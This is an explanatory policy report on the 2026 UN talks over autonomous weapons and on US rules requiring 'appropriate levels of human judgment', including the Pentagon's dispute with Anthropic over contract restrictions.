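The review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, but the proposal failed. Early on 21 November, delegates agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction that week.

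The verb was a compromise. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

A News reports that, under the mandate, an expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

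Both descriptions of the result are fair. The group's earlier mandates were to formulate elements of an instrument, and this one is to formulate the instrument itself. But states have only postponed their disagreement over binding rules to 2028, when any state that opposes such rules can still withhold its consent.

The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to adopt a resolution, and resolutions on autonomous weapons have drawn large ones. In October 2026, 163 states backed one in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. A similar resolution drew 156 votes the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The wording also seems to have become stronger. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", while the ICRC describes the 2026 one as a call to negotiate an instrument.

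These votes are not binding, and voting for a resolution is easier than committing to a treaty. More than twice as many states voted for the October resolution as had asked for negotiations on binding rules by September. An "instrument" can be a political declaration, so a government can support one without accepting any legal duty.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate it in another forum, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. A majority could then adopt strong rules, but the United States, Russia and China all stayed outside the mine treaty and might well stay outside one on autonomous weapons. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A weaker rule that binds the army using these weapons may protect people on the ground better than a strict rule that doesn't bind it.

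### What American policy asks for

The Pentagon's directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although American officials often assure the public that there is one. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means taking part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not controlling it manually. A commander who sends out the Harpy after studying the area and the enemy's radars could meet that standard, even though nobody approves the dive.

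*Human Responsibility Retained* describes "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. A defensive system shooting down drones may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a crowded city, and two functions of the same weapon may need different amounts. The article also says that operators must in practice be able to intervene and override the system when necessary. This goes further than the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which does not require an override.

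The directive does set some firmer conditions. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Most new autonomous weapons outside the exemptions also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

*Human Responsibility Retained* acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback. If no level of judgment is ever specified, officers under pressure can exercise less and less of it without breaking a rule. Its example is the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza, which took place under Israeli rules, not American ones. It suggests minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

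In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, in which it expects AI to initiate more actions while humans monitor. The doctrine needed no change in policy, because the directive already allows such supervision for weapons, and nothing governments agreed in September rules it out. It appeared within weeks of the strike on the school in Minab, where officials thought some staff had relied too heavily on software.

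President Trump's June 2026 order to rewrite the directive could change more. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a new version by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

Changes to the directive may also affect private contracts. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and resisted added restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, referred to the existing policy requirements for human control. If that agreement follows later changes to the policy, a looser directive would also loosen the contract.
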